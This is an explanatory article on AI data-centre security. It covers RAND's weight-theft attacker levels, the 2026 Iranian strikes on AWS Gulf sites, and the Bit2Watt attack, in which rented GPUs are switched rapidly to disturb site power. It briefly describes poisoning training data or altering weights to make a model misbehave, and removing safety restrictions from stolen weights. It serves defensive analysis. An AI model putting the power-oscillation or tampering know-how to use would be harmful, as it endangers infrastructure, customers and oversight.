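# Data-centre security for AI training and inference

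## What an AI data centre holds and who might attack it

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computers for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Securing it means preventing attackers from stealing or tampering with what the computers hold, or stopping the computers from running. The work covers guards, fences, power, cooling, chips, networks and staff.

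A small number of sites hold much of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and permits, tracks 99 sites whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in all. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak of about 11. The largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has roughly the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, the Nvidia chips usually used for such comparisons. Late in 2025, 13 large US sites accounted for about 15% of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. These are outside estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI expects about four in five of its figures for computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the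 true value.

### Training, inference and weights

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists of an architecture, which is the structure engineers design, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers set by training. During training, computers feed the model a piece of data, measure the error in its prediction, and work out which way to nudge each weight to reduce that error. Engineers call these nudges gradients. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights encode what the model has learned.

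Inference is the use of the finished model. The computers run a user's text through the weights and produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training and inference both consist mostly of simple arithmetic on enormous tables of numbers, and an accelerator is a chip that does much of this arithmetic in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates. Google also designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

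Model weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than any single use of it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, but the structure of the weights may reveal it. Nobody monitors what a stolen copy does or prevents its holder from removing the restrictions that the developer trained into it.

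### A request and a training job, zone by zone

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. It adapts this scheme from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers.

When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract, the request enters the data centre through the access zone, which connects to the outside world. There it reaches the AI gateway, software that can check the user's identity, limit how many requests each customer makes, count tokens, filter out forbidden content and choose a server to do the work. The gateway then passes the request to the accelerators in the computing zone. Each accelerator has a stack of very fast memory in the same package, which holds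 the model's weights and the intermediate results it has stored from the conversation so far. The chip must often reload both from that memory for every token it produces. While a model is serving customers, a working copy of its weights must therefore be in the memory of the machines that answer them.

If the assistant needs the contract's text, it fetches it from the storage zone or the customer's own systems. The answer returns through the gateway, while logs of the exchange go to the management zone, where security staff check them for signs of misuse.

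A training job takes a different route. The raw data comes in through a data transfer node, a machine in the access zone that moves large volumes between the site and outside storage. The data goes to the storage zone, and programs convert the text, images and video into a form the model can learn from. A scheduler in the management zone then assigns the job to a set of servers. Each accelerator works on its own share of the data, and the accelerators keep exchanging gradients to stay synchronised. In the largest clusters, tens of thousands of accelerators take part. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights and training state, to the storage zone. A long run can therefore leave a series of partly trained models, and each one that staff keep also needs protection.

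The management zone operates beneath all of this. Every server has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on the motherboard that lets staff remotely restart the machine, update its built-in software and control how it boots. The BMC sits on a separate network and works independently of the server's operating system, so staff can use it even when the server has crashed. But an attacker who takes over a BMC is working below most of the software that would normally detect an intruder.

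Guo and Tomlinson's four zones exclude the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff, and the operational technology (the control systems that run power and cooling). A zone diagram of one site also doesn't show training that spans several sites. Microsoft, for instance, links data centres in different places over dedicated fibre to train one model, so an attacker could target the long cables as well as the buildings.

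### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers sort the harm an attacker can do under three headings: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. In an AI data centre, it applies most obviously to model weights, but also to users' prompts and private training data. RAND (2024) reports that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

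Integrity means that data and software stay as their owner left them. An attacker might add poisoned examples to the training data, or alter the stored weights, so that the model gives wrong answers in situations the attacker chooses. The model would keep running, so its owner might not notice for a long time. Integrity can also fail without an attacker, as in the silent data corruption that Guo and Tomlinson describe, where a defective chip that passed factory testing makes arithmetic errors without raising an alarm. Such errors make tampering harder to spot, because a strange result may come from a defective chip rather than an attack.

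Availability means that the system works when people need it. The newest sites are so large that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single server failure can cascade and halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Checkpoints limit the loss because staff can restart from the last one. An attacker could stop a run by deliberately causing failures on a larger scale, for example by cutting the power or cooling. Attackers can also disrupt a model in public use by flooding it with requests that each need a lot of computation.

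### RAND's five classes of attacker

How much protection an AI data centre needs depends on who might attack it. Security that stops an amateur will not keep out an intelligence service, and before 2024 AI companies and governments had no common way to describe which kind of attacker a company had prepared for. RAND set out to create one for the theft of model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights.

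The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (wiretaps, for example), physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted staff. Most of the vectors have already worked against real organisations, though not necessarily AI companies.

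RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Means behind one operation | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Entering through a known software flaw that the owner has not patched |
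| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password and login code |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Bribing an employee |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as interception | Getting an agent hired |
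| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Armed break-in |

RAND estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method of attack. Bribery has at most a 20% chance of success for an amateur or a lone professional, and 60–80% for a crime syndicate. Planting an employee has at most a 20% chance for non-state attackers, 40–60% for an ordinary state operation, and more than 80% for a top-priority one. An armed break-in has a 20–40% chance for an ordinary state operation and 60–80% for a top-priority one.

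These percentages assume a target with roughly SL1 protection, and "success" means one useful step towards the weights, which may still be several steps away. So an amateur can have a 40–60% chance of taking such a step by exploiting unpatched software, even at a company whose overall security should keep amateurs from the weights. The percentages are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but agreed much less about spies, physical entry and attacks by states.

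Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL1 a company can rely on the physical security of its cloud provider. SL2 calls for guards, a visitor log and physical login keys, which defeat the sort of phishing service that criminals can rent for $400 a month. SL3 is the first level to address insiders. It adds regular searches of the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices, and software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them freely. At SL4 the critical protections move from software to hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At SL5 the stored weights sit on a completely isolated network, and nobody goes near them unsupervised. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that a strong attacker will get through some of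 them.

The wording for SL5, the top level, is weaker than for the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. Engineers have since started writing a standard for it. The experts also disagreed about the goal itself, as some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

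On this scale, strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent network security does not help if a forgotten second copy of the weights sits on a badly protected server. The levels also measure only protection against theft. RAND left out integrity and availability, so a site could in principle meet SL4 and still be shut down by an attack on its power supply.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names China and Russia as likely to try both theft and sabotage. It notes that Chinese state hackers have already stayed inside important US networks undetected for months or years. The public record probably understates the problem. Government specialists told RAND that the great majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, and companies do not always report what they find. For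 example, after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided that the intruder was acting alone and did not notify the authorities. Guo and Tomlinson add AI agents as a newer kind of insider, because they carry out tasks on their own inside a company's systems and so have some of the access that an employee would.

### Why a building can guard weights better than ideas

Few other secrets are as large as model weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model. Nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason. A thief has to move a very large file out over a network or on a physical device, and the defender can watch for both. Few people need to read the whole file, because researchers and customers can use the model through software that returns answers without releasing the weights. A company can therefore keep the copies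 in a limited number of places and concentrate its guards, cameras and monitoring there.

The machines that serve customers must be online around the clock, so the copies of the weights they use cannot be completely isolated. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible.

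Research ideas are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, applied the same method to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Yet a valuable technique may fit into a few sentences. Participants in the project's expert workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

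Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for ideas. Most carry over from the work on model weights, but six are new. Several of the new ones make ideas hard to protect because they don't require the attacker to go near a data centre. These include reading a screen over somebody's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and former employees taking what they know to their next job.

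The report again sets out five levels against the same five classes of attacker, but the main defence for ideas is compartmentalisation, which means each person learns only what the job requires. At the lower levels, this is little more than discretion about who gets which document. At the highest, it means no remote work on the protected ideas, on-site living quarters and restrictions on travel. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so these rules hinder a laboratory's work far more than a locked server room does. A company may reasonably choose level 4 for its weights, for example, and level 2 for its ideas.

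Whether stealing a model's weights or its training method does more damage depends on the thief. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief also has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Securing the data centre helps a lot to prevent the theft of weights but does little to stop a method from leaking.

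### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama and Google with Gemma. Anyone can download these models, run them and train them further. An attacker has no need to steal weights that are already public, so RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of them.

The machines that run an open model still need protection. A hospital that uses one to summarise patient records has the same duty to keep those records private as it would with a secret model, and it needs the service to stay up. If it trains the model further on its own data, the resulting weights are not public and may be worth protecting too. It also has to make sure that the copy it runs is the one the developer released. Guo and Tomlinson report a significant rise in incidents involving malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and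 a hospital that installs one could give an attacker access to its systems.

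## The March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one was in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organisations, from banks to developers of AI models. These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war (Kahn, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes caused a loss of availability, some of it permanent, but no theft.

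### What the drones hit

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in late February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In its public incident log, AWS (2026) wrote that "objects" struck one of its UAE data centres at about 16:30 local time (12:30 UTC) on 1 March, causing sparks and a fire. The fire brigade then shut off power to the building, including its generators, so the backup meant for grid failures could not keep the data centre running.

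About 17 hours later, AWS began investigating failures at a second UAE site and, within minutes, at one in Bahrain. It was Monday morning in the Gulf but still the evening of Sunday 1 March in Seattle, where AWS has its headquarters, which may explain why some accounts date all the events to 1 March. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, written by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, places the UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March, which fits Seattle time but not Gulf time.

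AWS confirmed almost 36 hours after the first impact that drones had directly hit the two UAE buildings and that a nearby strike had damaged the one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

The failures spread to the rented machines, file storage, databases and monitoring that AWS customers use to build their own services. Kahn reported outages in banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, but nobody has said publicly whether the strikes affected that work.

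### Availability zones and the second failure

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone consists of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region lie up to 60 miles (about 100 km) apart, so that a local accident should not disable more than one.

The design depends on zones failing independently. If each of three zones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down on a given day, and the failures are independent, at least two will be down together on about three days in a million, or roughly once in 900 years. A customer who keeps copies in several zones can then treat the risk of losing more than one at once as negligible.

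Moving the zones further apart would make them less likely to be hit by the same accident, but it would also slow the many databases that copy data synchronously, because these don't confirm a change until a second zone has stored it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal takes a millisecond to travel 100 km and back, which is about the delay AWS aims for. In Data Center Dynamics' *AWS infrastructure SVP criticizes how Azure and Google Cloud define availability regions*, AWS executive DeSantis argued that extra distance brings diminishing returns after a few miles.

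AWS lists power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods as shared hazards, but not war. An attacker can deliberately target several zones, so the multiplication behind the 900-year figure no longer applies.

The UAE region had three zones. When the first lost power, file storage kept running normally, as designed, and customers who had spread their work over several zones could carry on. Customers crowding into the other two zones had to wait longer for new machines. Then a second zone failed. AWS had built its storage service to survive the total loss of one zone, and customers now saw high failure rates when saving and retrieving data. Machines already running in the third zone kept working, but nobody could start new ones anywhere in the region. The control panel customers use to manage their systems, which they needed to move their work elsewhere, also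 broke down.

Customers could not rely on a neighbouring region either. The software company Kong tried to move its Middle East service to the undamaged zones in Bahrain, but essential AWS services there were not responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

### From hours to months

AWS first expected recovery to take several hours. It raised the estimate to at least a day on 2 March and to several months by 30 April, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from the database company MongoDB to its customers. On 15 September AWS gave up on data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in the first UAE zone because it could not recover any of it, Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Work continued on the other two UAE zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain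 for early 2027. In mid-November AWS still listed both regions as disrupted.

Most customers had already restored their systems elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. Those in Bahrain had about a month to do so, because only one zone there failed in March and the whole region did not go offline until a second failed in April. After that, MongoDB could offer no way to recover data stored only in Bahrain. AWS had been urging customers since the first days of March to copy their data out of the region, and those who did lost much less than those who waited for repairs.

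### Iran's reasons and the later attacks

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the Bahrain strike was meant to find out what part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, which implies that Iran did not already know. Jarnecki and Sylvia at RUSI also think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites ran military work. They still judge the UAE strikes deliberate, because the drones could reliably hit a target of that size and Iran had been striking other Gulf targets with some precision. The evidence that the March strike in Bahrain was deliberate is weaker, since Iran claimed a deliberate attack but AWS described a strike nearby.

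The later attacks leave less doubt. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon centre in Bahrain in retaliation for assassinations (Ynetnews, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility (UNN, *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*). On 21 July the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to Kamiar (2026), *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, this was a response to a US attack the day before on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Iran also cited Amazon's work for US military intelligence.

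By August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including an Iranian site hit by the United States, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published by Egypt Independent. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites. In October, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV repeated the threat against American data centres and AI facilities in *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026) and extended it to undersea cables.

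Whether such strikes are lawful depends on what a data centre is used for, which an attacker can rarely see. The law of war protects civilian sites, but a site that a military also uses can become a lawful target, though only if the expected military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish which customers' work runs in which building, and they can move it between buildings without notice. The RUSI paper expresses doubt that military use of the Gulf sites, if there was any, would have justified the harm to civilians.

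### Why concentrated computing attracts attack

A few very large sites, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, already hold a noticeable share of the world's AI computing power, and the UAE planned a campus on a similar scale. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, describes a 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion. At that price, the whole campus would cost $150 billion. In March, all the data centres in the six Gulf monarchies had a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*.

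Few companies can afford to build data centres on Amazon's scale. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, as Haranas reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Four of these companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, share a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing. An attack on one of them can therefore affect banks, AI developers and a government at once.

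How an attacker exploits this concentration depends on their motive. A thief who wants model weights needs the machines intact and the owner unaware. A concentrated site attracts such a thief because the weights, the staff who handle them and the network links are in one place.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI work needs a lasting outage. A single attack achieves more when more of the rival's computing power sits on one site. The attacker may also want the damage to look like an ordinary breakdown, because an attack invites retaliation when it is obvious who carried it out.

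Coercion requires the victim to know who attacked and to expect more attacks. Iran's behaviour fits this motive best. It published target lists, claimed its strikes and sometimes exaggerated them. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE's location, which was not public at the time. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct. Jarnecki and Sylvia write that such attacks undermine the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, use up scarce air defence missiles, and hurt American companies on which the US stock market depends. Iran could achieve all of this without knowing whether a given server held military data.

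### Moving a web service and moving a training run

Some AWS customers recovered quickly because a web service is fairly easy to move. Each request is a small, separate job. If a copy of the software and data exists in Frankfurt, the owner can redirect users there within hours, starting with a few machines and adding more as they become available. AI inference can be moved in much the same way if the other site has a copy of the weights and free accelerators.

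The accelerators in a synchronised training run must keep exchanging gradients, so losing some of them stops the rest until staff restart the run from a checkpoint. Replacement chips also need very fast links between them, so a thousand spare accelerators in each of 50 cities cannot replace 50,000 in one building. Some developers train across several sites, but only over dedicated connections they have built in advance.

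A hypothetical training run needs 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. If a strike destroys the site on the first day and the owner finds only 20,000 free accelerators elsewhere, the same work takes at least 450 days. Even 20,000 could be hard to find. Justin Copie, who runs a company that partners with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI already is.

A developer who keeps checkpoints only at the training site can also lose months of work in one fire, just as AWS customers lost whatever they had stored only in Bahrain. Keeping a copy far away costs little compared with the training run. It preserves the progress, but the developer would still need working chips to continue.

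### The Gladstone report on cheap sabotage

A year before the strikes, Edouard and Jeremie Harris had warned that AI data centres were easy to disable. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. They had spent a year on the research and visited a data centre of a leading US technology company with former special forces soldiers. Perrigo described their findings in April 2025 in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

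They claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The public version of their report does not explain how. They also report an attempted attack on one component that would have shut down a whole site for months if it had worked, and another case in which intruders stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. They name neither company.

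The length of the outage depends on spare parts. China makes many of the transformers, generators and other components that data centres need, and some have waiting lists of several years. The brothers expect China to delay deliveries further if it believes that the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They write that longer delivery times for Chinese parts would be a sign of this.

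The $20,000 figure cannot be checked without the missing details. It would put the attack slightly above the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for a lone professional and far below the $1 million it assumes for a crime syndicate, so its accuracy matters greatly for judging who could afford the attack. A former employee had made separate accusations about OpenAI, which replied that the claims seemed outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence services outmatch the defences of US AI companies. But he was talking about hacking and theft, so his comment is not evidence of what sabotage would cost.

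The March strikes support the general point that limited damage from outside can cause a very long outage. They don't confirm the Gladstone scenario, in which someone secretly disables an American site in peacetime for the price of a used car. Dependence on Chinese parts is plausible, but the claim about them also relies on a guess about China's intentions. The proposed warning sign is weak too, because the construction boom has lengthened waiting times anyway, and a buyer could not easily tell whether a supplier was delaying an order deliberately or had too many orders to fill.

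### Protecting a site

Ordinary perimeter defence consists of high fences, barbed wire, guarded entrances and cameras. It is there to stop people on the ground, and it remains necessary against thieves and saboteurs. A drone flies over it. Much of the equipment that keeps the servers running also stands outdoors, including chillers, diesel generators and gas turbines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, points out that an attacker can take a site offline by destroying some of the chillers without touching the servers. (An attacker who can manipulate the power supply may not need explosives at all.)

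#### Distance and spare capacity

Storing copies far away is the cheapest way to protect data. The copies have to be outside the area that one enemy can reach, and the Gulf strikes hit two countries within a day. Synchronous copying to a site 4,000 km away adds at least 40 milliseconds to every confirmed change, compared with one millisecond between neighbouring zones. Most owners would instead copy changes a little later and accept that they may lose the last few seconds or minutes of data in a strike, which hardly matters for backups and checkpoints.

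Distant copies have other weaknesses. They depend on long cables, and Kahn counts 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea, another conflict zone. Governments may also want their citizens' data to stay in the country. The RUSI paper treats the strikes as a reason not to rely on local storage alone, and cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and Estonia, which keeps a "data embassy" abroad. A state that stores data abroad has to trust a foreign government and, usually, an American company that may itself be a target.

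Spare computing power is much harder to provide than spare storage. At Stargate UAE's price, a second gigawatt kept idle for emergencies would tie up $30 billion in hardware that ages quickly. A developer is more likely to run both sites at full load and decide in advance which work to drop if one fails. Dropping experiments and training first protects the most important customer services.

#### Hardening and air defence

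Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that little can be done to harden what is effectively a giant warehouse against bombs and drones. UAE officials still hope to reduce the risk. According to The Straits Times, they now expect to spread most of the 5-gigawatt project over several sites, build some of them underground, and perhaps put the most sensitive data inside mountains. They are also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and install extra power and cooling systems. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said only that work was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review.

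Extra cooling and power equipment, spaced apart and behind walls, looks like the best value among these measures because it protects the parts that are easiest to break. Putting the data centre underground protects the servers better, but nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that releases a gigawatt of heat still has to be open to the air.

The redesign also includes electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles. Few companies could operate such defences without a government, and interceptors are in short supply. Each interceptor that guards a data centre is unavailable for an airport or a power station, and depleting interceptor stocks was probably one of Iran's aims. Air defence makes most sense where so much equipment is already installed that moving it would cost more than defending it.

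#### Choosing the country

Companies that have not yet built data centres in the Gulf can go elsewhere. The region still offers cheap energy, investors and a position between Europe and Asia, but insurance has become more expensive and some insurers no longer accept certain risks, according to Egypt Independent. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the UAE campus, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* noted in September that nobody had signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. Stargate UAE's first phase is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

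The choice of country is the most effective defence against this kind of attack, since a site in the American Midwest is far from Iranian drones. That choice does nothing against the secret sabotage that the Harris brothers describe, and little against hackers. Winter-Levy expects physical attacks on data centres to spread beyond the Middle East.

### The case for fewer sites

Every remedy that spreads computing over more places makes theft easier. Each site that answers users needs its own working copy of the weights, and each adds technicians, suppliers, locks and network links to watch. Suppose each site has a 5% chance per year of losing its weights to a thief, independently of the others. The yearly risk is 5% with one site but about 40% with ten, because the thief has to succeed only once. Spreading out does reduce the damage from an outage, since losing one of ten equal sites removes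 only a tenth of the capacity.

One well-funded site may also be better protected than any of ten average ones, because an owner with fewer entrances to guard can afford closer searches and more careful vetting. The best number of sites therefore depends on whether theft or interruption would do more harm. A developer whose unreleased model would be dangerous if stolen has reason to keep it at very few sites, even at the risk of a long stoppage. A company that runs an open model for hospitals should use more sites, because the weights are public and the service must stay up.

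A developer can avoid part of this conflict by keeping encrypted backups offline in a distant vault, with the key stored elsewhere. This is possible because a backup, unlike a working copy, doesn't need accelerators or users. A burglar who took the disks couldn't read the weights without the key. If a strike destroyed the training site, the weights would survive, although work would have to wait until the developer found somewhere to run them.

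## The Bit2Watt attack on data-centre power

Bit2Watt is an attack in which a cloud customer makes rented accelerators switch rapidly between heavy work and near-idleness, so that their changing demand disturbs the site's electricity supply. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), a paper from Zhejiang University in China, described the attack in July 2026 and tested parts of it on real hardware. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and enough chips, but the number of chips required is the main uncertainty.

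### From the grid to the chip

Transformers step down the high-voltage electricity from the grid, and switchboards divide it among halls and rows of racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain at a 150-megawatt (MW) Meta site with five buildings and 83,000 Nvidia GB200 accelerators. Each main switchboard handles about 3 MW, of which Meta planned 2.7 MW for computing and 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery. Smaller panels feed the racks, where power supplies convert the current into the form the chips need.

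A large data centre normally has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), with batteries or a flywheel, between the grid and the servers. When the grid voltage drops, the UPS takes over almost instantly and powers the servers until the voltage recovers or backup generators start. The cooling system's fans, pumps and chillers need electricity too. If they stop, the chips soon have to slow down or switch off, even if the chips still have power.

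### Why training makes demand swing

The accelerators in a synchronised training run all calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange gradients. Each draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and may draw little more than its idle power while it waits. An Nvidia H100's demand drops by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new rack power supply. If 100,000 accelerators each drop by 500 watts, the site's demand falls by 50 MW and jumps back when the next round of calculation begins.

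*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that most of this variation in one large training job lay between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). It explains that the frequency matters as well as the size because grids and generators have natural frequencies, and small pushes at one of these add up, as they do on a playground swing. Long transmission lines respond below 1 Hz, neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 Hz. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida, whose output swung by about 200 MW, drove oscillations that ended only when operators disconnected it.

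Ordinary AI work already causes visible swings. The utility Dominion Energy recorded demand in its area rising and falling about every 2.5 seconds and at first mistook this for a stability problem in the grid, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

### What Bit2Watt showed on real hardware

Bit2Watt requires only the ability to choose which programs run on rented chips, which every cloud customer has. Ji and colleagues cite rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU per hour and expect an attack to need only a few minutes. They tested one program written solely to make power use swing and another that hid the swings inside the training of a small language model. The disguised program gave them less control over the timing but produced larger swings and was harder to detect.

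On six Nvidia GPU models, a single chip's power demand swung by 103 to 355 watts, between 1,200 and 6,000 times a second. These swings are hundreds of times faster than those in normal training.

The team then attacked a small power system in its laboratory, which drew about 8 kilowatts and included six GPUs, household appliances and a solar inverter (the device that converts a solar panel's output for the grid). The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the UPS turned part of the disturbance into slower distortions that travelled towards the grid. The ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended limit. Ji and colleagues calculate that such distortion could overheat equipment and trip protective switches, which would stop the servers.

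The Bit2Watt paper also reports measurements, taken without an attack, from a working server room with about 100 GPUs. Lowering the voltage from 225 to 195 volts barely changed the room's power use, because the equipment drew more current to compensate. This keeps the chips running, but on a weak grid the extra current pulls the voltage down further.

### What it showed only in simulation

The most alarming figures come from computer models. One represents a 1 MW local grid in which 1,000 GPUs make up about a quarter of demand, and solar panels and similar sources supply 90% of the power. These sources lack the heavy spinning machinery that steadies a conventional grid. The attack raised total harmonic distortion, which compares unwanted frequencies with the main current, to 46.8%, against a guideline of 13%. The damping ratio, a measure of how fast oscillations die away, fell from 0.46 with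 200 GPUs to −0.27 with 1,000, and a negative ratio means that oscillations grow.

At 46.8% distortion, the total current is only about 10% higher than it would be without the unwanted frequencies, because they combine with the main current as squares. Ji and colleagues overstate the effect when they interpret the figure as nearly half the current doing no useful work.

The model also favours the attacker. It assumes that all 1,000 GPUs switch at the same moment. In the formula printed in the paper, their combined demand swings by 400 kilowatts and is negative for part of each cycle, as if the GPUs were generating electricity. The team measured swings of 204 to 265 watts in the same type of GPU, which would give at most 265 kilowatts for 1,000 of them. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the predicted damage is probably too high.

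In another simulation, of the European transmission grid, a disturbance equal to 2% of total demand spread in 13 stages, disconnected 1,238 lines and cut off about 81% of the load. There is little basis for trusting such a forecast, because Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave electrically and found no model of a specific site that had been validated against an independent, measured disturbance.

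### Slow swings travel further

*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a site's own power equipment largely absorbs swings as fast as Bit2Watt's. Swings below 10 Hz pass through it and can reach the wider grid. Alexakis and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who rents many machines under false identities and runs deliberately inefficient training jobs in sync. The GPU they tested could produce such swings at up to about 5 Hz.

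With permission, researchers made part of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers vary its load once a second. In a laboratory about 1 km away, the voltage varied by 0.2 volts at the same rate. The change was about a thousandth of ordinary mains voltage, but it shows that coordinated computing can affect the voltage outside the building.

A harmful swing would take far more machines. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a large customer's swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. At 500 watts per accelerator, an attacker would need about 20,000 accelerators to reach that limit. Renting them would cost up to $60,000 an hour at the prices Ji and colleagues cite. Cloud companies cap how much one customer can rent, so the attacker would also need many false accounts that nobody links to each other.

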